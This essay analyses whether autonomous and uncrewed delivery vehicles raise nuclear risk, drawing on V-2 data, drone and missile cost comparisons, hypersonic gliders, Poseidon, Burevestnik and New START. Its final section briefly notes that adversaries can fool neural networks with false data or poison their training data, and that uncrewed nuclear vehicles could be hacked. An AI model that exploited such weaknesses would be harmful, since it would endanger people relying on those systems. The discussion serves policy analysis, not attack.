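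Wartime London allows the opposite comparison, between different vehicles carrying roughly the same explosive. Germany attacked the city with the V-2, a ballistic missile, and the V-1, an early cruise missile that flew slower than sound. Each released about as much energy as a tonne of TNT. The 518 V-2s that landed in London killed 2,754 people, an average of 5.3 each. V-1s killed an average of 2.2 each. Fetter attributes most of the difference to warning, because Londoners could take cover when a V-1 approached but had no time to before a V-2 hit.

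Changing the warhead multiplied deaths by thousands, compared with about 2.4 for changing the vehicle. For nuclear weapons, this strongly supports the sceptic's premise that the payload causes the harm.

The vehicle still matters, though, because the two effects multiply. In Fetter's estimates, civil defence saves about 3 people from the conventional warhead and 20,000 from the nuclear one. A vehicle that arrived without warning could kill many of those 20,000 people, even if its warhead were no more powerful. Whether an autonomous vehicle would take away warning depends on the vehicle. A slow, noisy drone gives people more time than a missile does, if someone notices it.

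The London averages also leave out the weapons that never arrived. By late in the war, British air defences were very good, but they could do nothing against the V-2, so it had an advantage in s as well as in h.

A weapon can also have effects out of proportion to the number of people it kills. Iraq launched about 38 missiles at Israel in 1991, and Fetter counts one death from them, excluding heart attacks, asphyxiations and car accidents caused by anxiety. Yet the attacks threatened to draw Israel into the war and break up the Arab coalition against Iraq. These missiles would add almost nothing to the formula's count of direct deaths, and any risk they added came from the possibility of a wider war.

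### When a missile is cheaper than an aircraft

A missile can be used only once, but most aircraft return and can fly again. The cost of one delivery by aircraft is therefore roughly the price of the aircraft times the chance of losing it, leaving aside fuel, upkeep and the crew. Fetter used this to calculate how high the loss rate must be before a missile becomes the cheaper way to deliver ordinary explosives.

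At a range of 500 km, using a simple single-stage missile is cheaper than using aircraft only if defenders destroy more than 35 percent of the aircraft on each sortie. For a modern two-stage missile with solid fuel, the threshold is 25 percent. Counting the sortie on which it is lost, an aircraft flies about three sorties on average at a loss rate of 35 percent and 50 at a loss rate of 2 percent.

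Real losses have rarely come near these thresholds. The United States lost 2 percent of its aircraft per sortie over Europe between August 1942 and May 1945, although it lost 20 percent in a raid on the heavily defended ball-bearing plant at Schweinfurt. North Vietnam shot down 3 percent of B-52s per sortie over Hanoi in 1972. In the mid-1970s the US Air Force expected to lose about 15 percent of its bombers per sortie against the Soviet Union, which had the most extensive air defences in the world. On cost alone, a state that wanted to drop explosives on a city 500 km away should nearly always have bought aircraft.

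States had other reasons to buy missiles. Missile attacks terrify people more than bombing does, missiles bring prestige, and a missile programme can pass as a civilian space programme. Fetter also thought that governments could keep better control of a weapon with no pilot, since "missiles do not defect". That reason applies equally to drones.

An attacker with a nuclear warhead may want only one delivery, so getting the vehicle back hardly matters, but speed and certainty of arrival matter a great deal. Fetter says this is why all five nuclear powers he counted relied mainly on ballistic missiles, which are also much cheaper than aircraft to keep on continuous alert.

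### The cheap cruise missile

Fetter also considered an attacker using unpiloted aircraft. The American sea-launched cruise missile then cost about $1.5 million and carried less than 500 kg for 1,300 km. Much of its guidance relied on sophisticated radar and digital matching of the ground below. Fetter expected cheap satellite navigation to replace this equipment, and forecast a simple cruise missile with the same range and payload for less than $250,000. With a propeller instead of a jet engine, it would cost less than $100,000 but fly much more slowly. He based the estimates on the prices of target drones and on conversations with engineers at three manufacturers.

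Fetter then compared the jet version with a strike aircraft that cost $19 million and carried 8,100 kg. Sixteen of the missiles would carry about the same load for $4 million. At those prices, the missiles would be cheaper only if more than about 21 percent of the aircraft were lost per sortie. Fetter wrote more cautiously that aircraft losses would have to exceed 15 percent. Even the cheap cruise missile would therefore have been a poor buy against most air defences of the time.

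Thirty-five years later, the forecast has come true in an unexpected way, through the Shahed drone rather than a cheaper Tomahawk. The Tomahawk's present price of $3.64 million is about the same as in 1991, adjusted for inflation. The Shahed costs around $35,000, whereas Fetter's propeller version would have cost roughly $230,000 in 2024 dollars. The Shahed also flies farther, about 2,000 km, but it carries only 40 to 50 kg, a tenth as much as Fetter's design. It therefore costs more per kilogram carried, at $700 to $900 compared with about $460.

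The price of $35,000 is uncertain. CSIS chose it as a midpoint between an early estimate of $20,000 and a widely cited $50,000, while a British analyst who had inspected parts of a captured drone put the cost nearer $80,000. Phenomenal World (2026) criticises the unscientific way such figures arise and spread between articles. Defence Blog's *Cheap drones are beating Russia’s billion-dollar air defenses* gives public estimates of $20,000 to $100,000 for Ukraine's own long-range drones, so at least the general range is plausible.

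CSIS calculated that Russia spent $350,000 per target struck with Shahed drones, about one in ten of which arrived. The Kh-22, the cheapest of its missiles by this measure, cost about $1 million per target. If a Shahed actually costs $80,000, the drone's figure rises to $800,000 and most of its advantage disappears. The Kh-22 also delivers explosive much more cheaply by weight. It carries about a tonne, so each kilogram delivered costs around $1,000, compared with at least $7,000 for the Shahed.

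The arrival rate may understate how often strike drones get through, because some of the drones launched are decoys. Russia launched 5,131 Shahed-type drones in December 2025, but only 3,065 were strike drones, and the rest were meant to distract the defenders (Anokhin, 2026, *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*). If the earlier data contained the same share of decoys, and no decoy counted as a hit, about 17 percent of the strike drones got through, which is still far below the figures for missiles.

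More recent data show the same gap. Ukraine often stops more than 85 percent of Shahed-type drones but has stopped only 10.2 percent of ballistic missiles in 2026, according to CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks*. CEPA's *How Russian Drone Developers Outpace the West* gives a typical interception rate of 80 to 97 percent for the Russian-built version of the Shahed. Defence has also become cheaper. Just Security reports that small interceptor drones made 70 percent of the Shahed interceptions in the Kyiv region in February 2026, and that Ukrainian firms were making as many as 1,000 a day. Ukraine's defences have adapted much as Bogosian expected, although a country that isn't at war may not have prepared in the same way.

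An arrival rate of one in ten is tolerable when the payload is 50 kg of explosive and the attacker can launch thousands, but it is very bad for a nuclear warhead. To get one warhead to its target, an attacker would need ten on average, compared with 1.1 using a missile that gets through nine times in ten. Nuclear weapons are expensive and hard to make, so the money saved by using a drone instead of a missile would be trivial compared with the cost of the extra warheads. Every drone that came down short would also leave the defender with a warhead or its remains.

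Drones may still help the missiles that fly alongside them. CSIS and CEPA say that mass launches clutter radar screens and use up the defenders' ammunition, which makes it easier for faster weapons to get through. The share of ballistic missiles that Ukraine intercepted fell by 36 percent between 2023 and 2025, but Russia increased its ballistic launches by over 700 percent in the same period, so drones were probably not the only cause. Any help from drones would raise s for the missile in the formula, so comparing the drone and the missile separately would leave it out. The gain is small for a missile that already arrives nine times in ten, but it could be larger against a country with strong missile defences.

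### Hypersonic weapons as a precedent

Like drones, hypersonic weapons have been called a new kind of threat. In January 2020 Thomas Modly, then acting Secretary of the US Navy, argued that they could "pose an existential threat to our nation". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets this claim beside a reply that closely resembles Bogosian's. The reply is that adversaries with ballistic missiles have long been able to attack the United States, so a nuclear-armed hypersonic glider adds nothing new, and a conventionally armed one is not an existential threat.

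The word "hypersonic" causes some of the confusion because it also applies to older missiles. The Minuteman III, which entered service in 1970, reaches Mach 23, or 23 times the speed of sound. Wright and Tracy point out that any ballistic missile with a range of more than a few hundred kilometres reaches hypersonic speed. Russia's Kinzhal, one of the best-known "hypersonic" weapons, is a ballistic missile launched from an aircraft and steered by fins on the way down. A glide vehicle differs in that it can manoeuvre for much of its flight.

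Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, tested the claims about speed with a computer model. They calculated how long a glider and a ballistic warhead of the same mass, launched on identical rockets, would take to fly between continents. The glider was slightly faster than a warhead on the usual high arc, because its path was shorter, but slower than a warhead on a low arc, because air resistance slows a glider all the way. A glider that begins at 6 km per second loses half its speed over 6,000 km.

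Tracy and Wright also checked whether gliders would be nearly invisible, as some proponents had claimed. Ground radar detects a glider late, because the curve of the Earth hides it until it is within a few hundred kilometres. But satellites can detect the rocket at launch and then the glider itself, which gets hot enough to glow in infrared. They calculated that the older American warning satellites could see a typical long-range glider for the first 19 minutes of its glide, and the newer ones for almost all of it. Once the newer satellites lost it, the glider could still reach any point in an area about the size of Pennsylvania. They judged the technology "evolutionary—not revolutionary". Bloomberg's *Why the US Is Playing Catch-Up on Hypersonic Weapons* (2026) still repeats a milder version of the claim, introducing these weapons as potentially hard to detect.

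Gliders are hard to intercept because their turns make their path difficult to predict and they spend most of their flight below about 100 km, where long-range American interceptors don't work. The Atlantic Council's *A vision for US hypersonic weapons* (2025) argues that there are essentially no effective defences against hypersonic weapons, especially on ships. Even if that is right, gliders may not be better than ballistic missiles whose warheads can manoeuvre near the target. The Congressional Budget Office concluded that gliders would probably be no more likely to survive than those missiles unless the defender had highly effective long-range defences, which no potential adversary of the United States had deployed. Gliders would also cost about a third more, at $17.9 billion against $13.4 billion for 300 missiles and 20 years of upkeep. Wright and Tracy found that the manoeuvring warheads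 did better than gliders in many scenarios, and that a glider loses range and speed each time it turns.

Hypersonic missiles are faster than stealthy cruise missiles but much more expensive. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports an estimate of about $15 million for each air-launched American hypersonic missile, and a cost of about $1.4 million for a stealthy cruise missile with a range of 1,000 km. The cheaper missile is good enough for the many targets that will still be there in two hours.

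Wright and Fetter (2026), in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*, found no "game-changing advance" in weapons that enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit. The Soviet Union put such a weapon into service in 1968, and China appears to have revived the idea in a 2021 test. The weapon could pass beneath current American long-range defences, but the same missile would deliver only a third to a half as much weight in warheads. If it delivered a third as many warheads and all of them got through, the attacker would gain only if defences would have stopped more than two-thirds of the warheads delivered the ordinary way.

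By the same arithmetic, Russia's Avangard glider probably delivers fewer warheads than the ordinary ones it replaces. The missile that carries it could carry six ordinary warheads but reportedly holds a single glider. Even if the glider always arrived, it would deliver more warheads only if fewer than one in six ordinary warheads got through. The share getting through would probably be much higher, because the United States does not rely on missile defence to stop a Russian attack. The glider makes more sense as insurance against better American defences in future, which is roughly how Russia describes it.

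The new vehicles could matter most by reducing the time available for a decision. An intercontinental missile on a normal path takes 30 to 35 minutes to arrive. After the warning system had detected and reported the attack, an American president would have as little as 20 minutes before the warheads exploded. Wright and Fetter calculate that an attack by fractional orbit could cut those 20 minutes to about 10. Radar would also confirm the attack later, and current US doctrine requires both satellites and radar to detect an attack before the country launches its land-based missiles in response. Wright and Fetter still expect the United States to have enough time to retaliate, so the attacker could not count on escaping punishment. But they warn that governments might respond by shortening their own decision times in a crisis, which would raise the chance of a mistaken launch.

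Wright and Fetter expect orbital weapons to improve stability if they penetrate defences more reliably than ordinary warheads, because governments would be more confident that they could retaliate after an attack and would have less reason to build more missiles. But they expect orbital weapons to harm stability if the weapons allow attacks with very little warning.

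## Nuclear payloads

The warhead does nearly all the harm in a nuclear attack, so an autonomous vehicle would add risk only if it delivered the warhead better than existing missiles do. It might travel farther or faster, be harder to destroy in a first strike, or get past defences that stop missiles. Missiles can already cross between continents in about half an hour, which leaves almost no room to improve range or speed. There is more room to improve the ability to survive a first strike and get past defences, and Russia has spent more than a decade working on an uncrewed vehicle meant to do both.

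Poseidon is an underwater vehicle launched from a submarine and powered by a small nuclear reactor. Journalists call it a drone, a torpedo and a doomsday weapon. It is probably the closest to autonomous nuclear delivery of any weapon a major power has tested.

### Russian claims and outside estimates

Lemmer (2022), in *Poseidon*, a brief for the Hertie School in Berlin, estimated that the vehicle is about 25 metres long, about four times the length of the American Mark 48 torpedo, and up to 2 metres across. Its reactor would give it practically unlimited range. It could dive to 1,000 metres, deeper than most crewed submarines, and would probably carry a 2-megaton warhead, though a larger or conventional one is possible.

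Two megatons is 20 times the yield of the warhead in Aguirre's San Francisco estimate, but it would not do 20 times the damage, because the area a warhead destroys grows more slowly than its yield. Lemmer notes that a missile warhead bursting in the air would probably do more damage than Poseidon exploding under water. Russian military analyst Dmitry Boltenkov, however, told *Izvestia* that the weapon would send a tsunami over everything on an opponent's coast, according to a Chinese summary, *俄军“波塞冬”核动力无人潜航器试验推进 “哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇已出海测试* (2026).

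Russian media reported plans for 30 Poseidons on four submarines. Lemmer expects each submarine to hold six, for a total of 24. The other six may be spares, or one of the figures may be wrong.

Many outsiders first took the weapon for propaganda because it became public in 2015 through a seemingly staged leak on Russian television. By 2022 most experts accepted that it was real. Satellites had photographed some of the special submarines, launch tubes and storage bays that a vehicle this big needs, and US intelligence had counted at least 11 tests. This is good evidence of a serious programme, but much weaker evidence of how fast, deep or quietly the vehicle travels. According to Asia Times, July Decarpentrie concluded in a 2025 journal article that nobody can assess its reported capabilities with much accuracy.

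The most important test so far took place in late October 2025. Putin said the navy had launched Poseidon from a submarine and, for the first time, started its reactor, which ran "for a certain period of time". If the reactor had never before started after a submarine launch, no earlier test had shown the weapon working as intended. Putin did not mention an ocean crossing or anything close to one.

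A week later Putin announced that Poseidon was ready for deployment (Cole, 2026, *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?*). But in July 2026 he said the project was in its final stage and moving towards combat duty (Petrov, 2026, *Беспилотный подводный аппарат "Посейдон" вскоре поставят на боевое дежурство*). The second statement is more modest and fits better with the state of the submarines.

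One of these, *Belgorod*, is a converted older design that has taken Poseidon to sea for testing. *Khabarovsk* is the first submarine designed to carry Poseidon. Construction began in 2014 and the navy expected it in 2020, but the shipyard did not launch it until November 2025. It first went to sea on 17 August 2026, according to Russian military blogs cited in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026). Work on a second submarine of the class began in 2025, and it is unclear whether work on the third has started.

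Russian sources disagree about when the navy will receive *Khabarovsk*. AiF's *Гроза океанов напугала Запад* (2026) forecast delivery at the end of 2026. The experts in the Chinese summary thought delivery might take another one or two years, with Poseidon's first patrols before 2030. In late November 2026, Cole found little independently verified information about whether Poseidon was operational.

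### Travel time

Reports usually give Poseidon's top speed as 60 to 70 knots, or 110 to 130 km/h. At 110 km/h, a journey of 10,000 km takes about 91 hours, which is about 180 times as long as an intercontinental missile needs. The table also includes Burevestnik, a Russian cruise missile with its own reactor.

| Vehicle | Speed | Time to cover 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | Up to about 24,000 km/h | About 30 minutes |
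| Burevestnik, on Russian figures | About 930 km/h | 11 hours |
| Poseidon, highest usual estimate | 130 km/h | 77 hours |
| Poseidon, lowest usual estimate | 110 km/h | 91 hours |
| Poseidon, at the speed of an American attack submarine | 46 km/h | 9 days |

The last row is only an illustration, because Russia has not published a quiet cruising speed for Poseidon. Poseidon probably has one, since moving faster under water makes more noise, and Lemmer expects that it might travel below its top speed to avoid detection. It would therefore be hard for Poseidon to combine the record speed and near-invisibility that Russian commentators attribute to it.

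A submarine could shorten Poseidon's journey by launching it closer to the target, but at 110 km/h it would have to be launched from within about 55 km to arrive in half an hour. A submarine that could get that close would have little need for a weapon with intercontinental range.

### Retaliation and surprise

A country planning a surprise nuclear attack would normally aim first at its opponent's nuclear forces, because whatever survives can strike back. Poseidon is badly suited to such a counterforce attack. It can reach only the coast, and American land-based missiles are far inland. It also takes days to arrive, and if the opponent discovered the attack in that time, it could disperse its bombers, send more submarines to sea or strike first.

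Retaliation has no such deadline, because cities cannot move and a government that has lost its own gains little from destroying the enemy's a few days sooner. Some analysts call Poseidon a "third-strike" weapon because it might arrive days after both sides had finished firing their missiles. Lemmer thinks that by then it could not limit the damage or help end the war, and would serve only as revenge. The threat of revenge can still deter an attack, provided the attacker believes it beforehand.

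Joshua Portzer, a US Navy officer whom Lemmer cites, disagreed in 2020, arguing that Russia could cripple the American fleet by using Poseidon in a surprise attack on a major naval base. He has a point about surprise, because four days of travel help the victim only if somebody detects the vehicle. An undetected one would arrive with less warning than a missile, because satellites detect missile launches almost at once. Such an attack could start a nuclear war, but it could not disarm the United States, which could still retaliate within the hour with its silo-based missiles and the submarines already at sea.

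### Does Russia need a way round missile defences?

When Putin unveiled Poseidon in March 2018, he justified it by saying that American missile defence would eventually bring about the "complete devaluation" of Russia's nuclear forces. *Russia's Latest Weapons Have Left Strategic Stability on the Brink of Collapse* (Starchak, 2026) describes an underlying fear among Russian planners that the United States could destroy most of their nuclear forces with precise conventional missiles, then use its defences to stop the few weapons Russia had left to fire back. Poseidon avoids those defences by travelling underwater.

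Rough arithmetic shows that this danger is far away. The New START treaty allowed Russia 1,550 deployed warheads, and in 2025 the United States had 44 interceptors designed to stop intercontinental missiles. If a first strike destroyed 90 percent of the Russian warheads, 155 would remain, and if every interceptor then destroyed one, Russia could still deliver 111. The first strike would have to destroy about 97 percent of the warheads before 44 perfect interceptors could destroy the rest, and real interceptors sometimes miss. James Mattis, then US defence secretary, reached the same conclusion in 2018, saying that Poseidon would not change the strategic balance because Russian missiles could already reach American cities.

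Poseidon, like Avangard, is insurance against defences that do not exist yet. Lemmer quotes experts who call it a "hedge", which seems fair because a weapon that takes 15 years to develop has to anticipate future defences. But it partly duplicates Russia's ballistic-missile submarines, which are also meant to survive a first strike. If the United States learned to find and sink those, perhaps with drones that hunt submarines, it could probably sink *Khabarovsk* too. Poseidon adds most in the narrower case where Russian submarines survive but missile defences stop nearly every missile they fire.

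The insurance is also expensive. *Khabarovsk* shares much of its hull design with the Borei class, whose submarines carry 16 ballistic missiles each, but it lacks the missile section and reportedly carries six Poseidons. Michael Kofman, an analyst of the Russian military whom Lemmer quotes, wrote that improving existing systems would have been "infinitely cheaper".

Poseidon therefore barely changes s, the chance that Russia's best vehicle delivers its payload. It also barely changes h, the number of deaths, because Russian missiles can already hit the same coastal cities. It could raise or lower w, the chance that leaders decide to attack. If Russian leaders really fear a disarming strike, being sure they can retaliate could lower w.

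Starchak expects Poseidon to do more harm than good. Countries announce intercontinental missile tests in advance, but Russia's foreign ministry says that no agreement obliges it to do the same for Poseidon. Starchak thinks this could keep the United States on constant alert. Russian officials also say that the vehicle can carry conventional or nuclear warheads, so a navy that detected one heading for its coast could not tell which it carried, or whether it was on a test run. These uncertainties could plausibly make a crisis worse, though nobody has measured the effect. They depend more on secrecy and an ambiguous payload than on autonomy, and a crewed submarine on an unannounced exercise can cause some of the same alarm.

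### Torpedo or drone?

Poseidon's degree of autonomy is one of the least documented things about it. Lemmer describes two possibilities. It may be a single-use torpedo that travels straight from its submarine to a city someone chose beforehand, with no further contact. Or it may be a vehicle that can roam the oceans for months, in regular contact with its commanders, until they order it to attack.

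The roaming vehicle sounds more autonomous, and in one sense it is, because it would have to navigate, avoid obstacles and stay hidden for months without a crew. Yet it leaves people more control over the attack, since they could decide whether to strike long after it had left port. The simple torpedo needs far less intelligence, but people have no part in anything it does after launch. (Whether anyone could recall it is also unknown.)

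The word "autonomy" adds to the confusion. Furgolle (2026) points out in *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain* that in industry it can mean how long a machine runs without outside energy. By that definition, Poseidon's reactor makes it one of the most autonomous vehicles ever built, even if it follows a preset course and makes no more decisions than a Second World War torpedo. Furgolle adds that a guided torpedo fits the literal definition of a drone, although people generally use that word for something reusable.

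Lenta.ru's *Российский ядерный «Посейдон» подежурит где-то в океане* (2026) reports a third version, from Boltenkov. He says that Poseidon can wait motionless somewhere in the ocean and activate when it receives a signal, which would make it almost impossible to find. Putin's account of the October 2025 test does not support this, since it mentions a launch, a reactor start and a period of running, but no long wait or signal.

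A more general reason for doubt is that fully autonomous operation under water is still at a very early stage, according to Furgolle's study, which covers reusable underwater drones but not torpedoes. Two of the main limits are endurance and communications. A reactor would solve the endurance problem but not the communications problem, because ordinary radio signals hardly penetrate seawater. A vehicle that has to wait for an order needs a way to receive it, and one that reports back risks revealing its position.

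None of these versions has to choose a target if it is sent against a city, but it might if it is sent against ships. In July 2018 Russia's defence ministry said that Poseidon would also enable the navy to fight aircraft carrier groups. A carrier sailing at 30 knots could be 5,000 km away by the time Poseidon had crossed an ocean, so Poseidon would need new instructions on the way or would have to find the ship with its own sonar. If it picked out the ship itself, it would be much closer to the autonomous weapon that diplomats have been trying to define. Lemmer thinks it would be hard to do either without risking detection, and reports that some analysts doubt the anti-ship role altogether, so the use that would need the most autonomy is also among the least credible.

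The command system might also add autonomy. Perimeter is a Soviet-era system intended to order retaliation if the country's leaders are dead. According to Asia Times, Thomas Siu argued in 2022 that if Perimeter lost contact with Moscow and its sensors detected signs of nuclear explosions, it could order Poseidons already on patrol to attack. This would come close to a machine deciding to launch, which is the most dangerous of the three kinds of autonomy. But in Siu's account, Perimeter could send the same order to all of Russia's remaining nuclear weapons. Any danger of a false order would therefore exist without Poseidon, and missiles would reach their targets days before Poseidon did.

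The basic idea behind Poseidon is not new either. In the 1950s Soviet designers worked on the T-15, a giant battery-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead for use against American naval bases, but the navy never deployed it. The physicist Andrei Sakharov later suggested a version powered by a reactor, which Soviet naval leaders rejected. If Poseidon only follows a preset course, its main advance on these plans is a working reactor small enough to fit in a torpedo.

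### Burevestnik and the North Korean drone

Burevestnik, roughly an airborne counterpart to Poseidon, is a cruise missile that reportedly uses a miniature reactor to fly low for thousands of kilometres, so that it can go around radars and missile defences. According to Cole, the Nuclear Threat Initiative counts at least 13 tests since 2016, with only two partial successes. An explosion during a test in 2019 killed five people.

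The test of 21 October 2025 went much better, and the International Institute for Strategic Studies judged it apparently the first successful long-endurance flight. Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, said the missile flew 14,000 km in about 15 hours. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reported that more tests seemed close in August 2026, when both of Russia's aircraft of one missile-tracking type arrived on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya.

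Gerasimov's figures imply a speed of about 930 km/h, which is ordinary for a cruise missile. Burevestnik's advantage is that it can take a very long detour and approach from a direction the defenders are not watching. Bombers and submarines already achieve much of this by carrying shorter-range cruise missiles part of the way, and a defender who spots Burevestnik can try to shoot it down like any other slow missile. *Russia readies for Burevestnik test season* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that observers believe the missile's reactor leaves a radioactive trail as it flies, a hazard that ordinary missiles lack. As with Poseidon, the new part is the engine. There is no sign that the missile chooses its own targets.

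In March 2023, North Korean state media announced an "underwater nuclear attack drone" called Haeil, which means tsunami. That April they said a second version had travelled a simulated distance of 1,000 km in 71 hours, and in January 2024 they reported a test of another version. South Korea's military said in 2023 that the North had probably exaggerated or invented its claims.

Even if North Korea's claims about Haeil are true, it travelled 1,000 km in 71 hours, or about 14 km/h. A ballistic missile covers the same distance in roughly ten minutes. Haeil could threaten ports in the region, but at 14 km/h it would take about a month to travel 10,000 km, and North Korea has never claimed a range close to that.

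A second route past defences could still be more useful to North Korea than to Russia. North Korea has far fewer warheads, and South Korea, Japan and the United States have missile defences nearby that might stop a significant share of them. But a country with few warheads can hardly risk wasting one, and the Haeil drone would have to travel slowly for days through waters that very capable navies patrol. North Korea would do better to put the warhead on a missile unless it thought the missile more likely to fail than the drone, and there is no public evidence that Haeil works that well.

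### What New START covered

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and a combined 700 deployed intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles, and heavy bombers. It did not cover Poseidon, which is none of these, or Burevestnik, which is a ground-launched cruise missile. An older treaty, which ended in 2019, banned ground-launched cruise missiles only if their range was between 500 and 5,500 km.

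Neither weapon fell outside New START because of its autonomy. Every ballistic missile that the treaty counted flies without a crew and guides itself to a preset target. A crewed Poseidon would still fall outside the treaty, because it would not be a ballistic missile or a bomber. The treaty did cover the Avangard glider, because the glider rides on a missile that was already counted. Russia showed Avangard to American inspectors in 2019.

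New START allowed either country to raise a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" in a joint commission, but gave neither a way to force the other to accept limits on it. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, before Poseidon had entered service.

The treaty's expiry probably matters more for old weapons than for new ones. The treaty limited Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads but never limited Poseidon. Thirty Poseidons would equal about 2 percent of those 1,550 warheads. Now that the limit is gone, Russia could add at least 30 warheads by putting extra ones on missiles it already has.

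A future treaty could cover Poseidon without defining autonomy. Governments could agree on a maximum number and let inspectors count the launch tubes on each submarine, much as they did for ballistic missiles. Arms control would become harder if the vehicle could operate without a submarine. Lemmer reports rumours of a version called Skif that would wait on the sea floor for an order to launch. Inspectors would then have no submarine in port to examine.

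The Seabed Treaty, to which Russia is a party, might apply to Skif. Beyond a coastal zone, it bans placing structures for launching nuclear weapons on the seabed, as well as the weapons themselves. A launch container fixed to the seabed would seem to violate the treaty, but it is less clear whether a vehicle that rested there and could move away would do so, because a submarine could do the same.

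The larger obstacle to any limit is that Russia sees little reason to accept one. Two weeks before New START expired, Starchak thought Moscow would trade its new weapons only for major concessions on American missile defence and conventional missiles, which Washington seemed unlikely to make. Starchak cites Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian major general, who expects that including Poseidon and Burevestnik in a new treaty will be extremely difficult unless the United States develops something comparable. Some American experts are already discussing whether to build a nuclear-powered underwater drone.

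## Human control over a weapon on its way

Counting launch tubes would limit how many Poseidons Russia had, but they would still have no crew. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, warn that an enemy could hack an uncrewed nuclear vehicle or its operators could lose control of it, either of which might cause unintended escalation. If they are right, autonomy adds a danger that has little to do with speed, range or the warhead, and Bogosian's list of existing vehicles does not address it.

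Most nuclear weapons already travel without a crew. Whether a drone removes people from delivery depends on which vehicle it replaces and who could have stopped that vehicle after launch.

### From the order to the impact

No country has publicly put a nuclear warhead on a loitering drone, so the last column of this table describes conventional weapons and what a nuclear version might allow.

| Stage | Crewed bomber | Ballistic missile | Cruise missile | Loitering autonomous vehicle |
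|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | People order take-off, which commits them to nothing | People order it, and cannot take the order back | People order it | People order an attack or only a patrol |
| On the way | Leaders can recall it, and the crew can refuse, report or turn back | Nobody can intervene | Usually nobody can intervene | Operators can intervene if it has a working link |
| Choice of target | People choose in advance, and the crew can divert | People choose in advance | People usually choose in advance | People set the area and type of target, and the vehicle may pick one |
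| Final approach | The crew can hold back until it releases the weapon | Nobody can intervene | Usually nobody can intervene | Operators can call it off if the design allows |
| If the radio fails | The crew follows standing orders and its own judgement | No effect | Usually no effect | The vehicle follows a preset rule |

During the Cold War, American bombers could take off on warning of an attack before anyone had decided to strike back. They flew towards the Soviet Union as far as a set point, where crews had orders to turn round unless they received a coded message to go on. A B-52 takes about nine and a half hours to fly 10,000 km, and for most of that time a president could call the bombers back.

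Arming a bomber with cruise missiles shortens this time. If the missiles match the Tomahawk's range and speed, the crew can release them 1,300 km from the target, and they then fly for an hour and a half with nobody aboard.

Once a crew has launched a ballistic missile, nobody can call back or disarm the warhead during the half hour it takes to reach another continent. Engineers could change this, since American missiles on test flights carry a device that lets safety officers destroy them if they go astray. In 1990 the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed putting a similar device on operational missiles to stop an unauthorised launch. One objection is that an enemy who learned the destruct code could destroy the whole force in flight.

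Some uncrewed weapons can receive orders in flight. Operators can send newer conventional Tomahawks to a different target over a satellite link. The Harop, an Israeli successor to the Harpy, has a camera and a data link that let an operator call off its final dive.

### What a crew adds

Replacing a ballistic missile with a drone would not reduce human control over the weapon after launch, and might increase it. If Poseidon could receive orders while crossing an ocean, its commanders would have days to stop it.

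A drone that replaced a crewed bomber could still be recalled if its communications link worked, but it would lose the crew's judgement. The B-21 may soon give the US Air Force the option of flying a nuclear bomber without a crew. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then commanded the service's nuclear bombers and missiles, said he wanted a pilot in the loop, particularly for nuclear missions.

Nobody has carried out a nuclear attack since 1945, so it is hard to say how much a crew's judgement matters. The crew that bombed Nagasaki had set out for Kokura and diverted after smoke and cloud hid the target, so their discretion changed which city they destroyed. Bomber crews also train to carry out any order that has the right codes, and they would rarely know enough to tell a mistaken order from a sound one.

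The best-known case of a crew holding back occurred on the Soviet submarine B-59 in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American warships dropped practice depth charges to make the submarine surface. It carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer aboard, the captain ordered the torpedo readied, and Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, helped calm him down. Another captain in the brigade doubted Orlov's account. If it is accurate, Arkhipov helped prevent a nuclear attack that the captain had nearly started without orders from Moscow.

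Recall affects the total risk most when the attacker has sent only bombers. Suppose that in the invented example a fifth of the major power's yearly chance of attack, or 0.0002, comes from mistaken orders. Suppose too that the attack uses only bombers, and that recall or refusal would stop half of the mistaken attacks. Replacing the bombers with drones that nobody could stop would then add 0.0001 × 0.90 × 50,000,000, or 4,500 expected deaths a year, the same as the 10 percent rise in willingness to attack. But if the same order also launched the country's ballistic missiles, the drones would add far less, because the missiles would have landed long before a bomber reached its turning point.

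### Why leaders may want no crew

Fetter remarked that missiles, unlike some pilots, do not defect. In 1976 the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko flew a MiG-25, then one of his country's most secret aircraft, to Japan. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that only a few trusted people control them. They also expect governments to tolerate more of the risks of automation if they doubt they could retaliate after a first strike.

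Whether removing the crew makes nuclear use less likely depends on who would otherwise start it. Without a crew, no rogue officer aboard can use the weapon, but no one aboard can refuse a reckless leader's order either. The danger from rogue officers also exists in democracies. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances.

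Firm control from the top also doesn't stop a leader from making mistakes, such as firing missiles because of a false alarm. Fetter expected the countries then acquiring missiles to be much more likely than the Soviet Union to use them by accident, and some of them to be less politically stable.

### Failures of uncrewed nuclear vehicles

Misidentified targets matter mainly if a nuclear-armed vehicle searches for ships or mobile missile launchers, since cities and missile silos don't move. People also misidentify targets. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

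Software can also fail in ways that a person would not. Horowitz and colleagues explain that an adversary can use false data to fool a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern image recognition, into making errors with high confidence. An adversary may also be able to corrupt its training data. Older programs that follow fixed rules are more reliable in predictable settings but often do badly in situations their designers did not foresee. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) likewise warns that AI weapons perform poorly in unfamiliar environments, and a nuclear war would be extremely unfamiliar. A hundred drones running the same program could also all make the same error, which a hundred human crews probably would not do.

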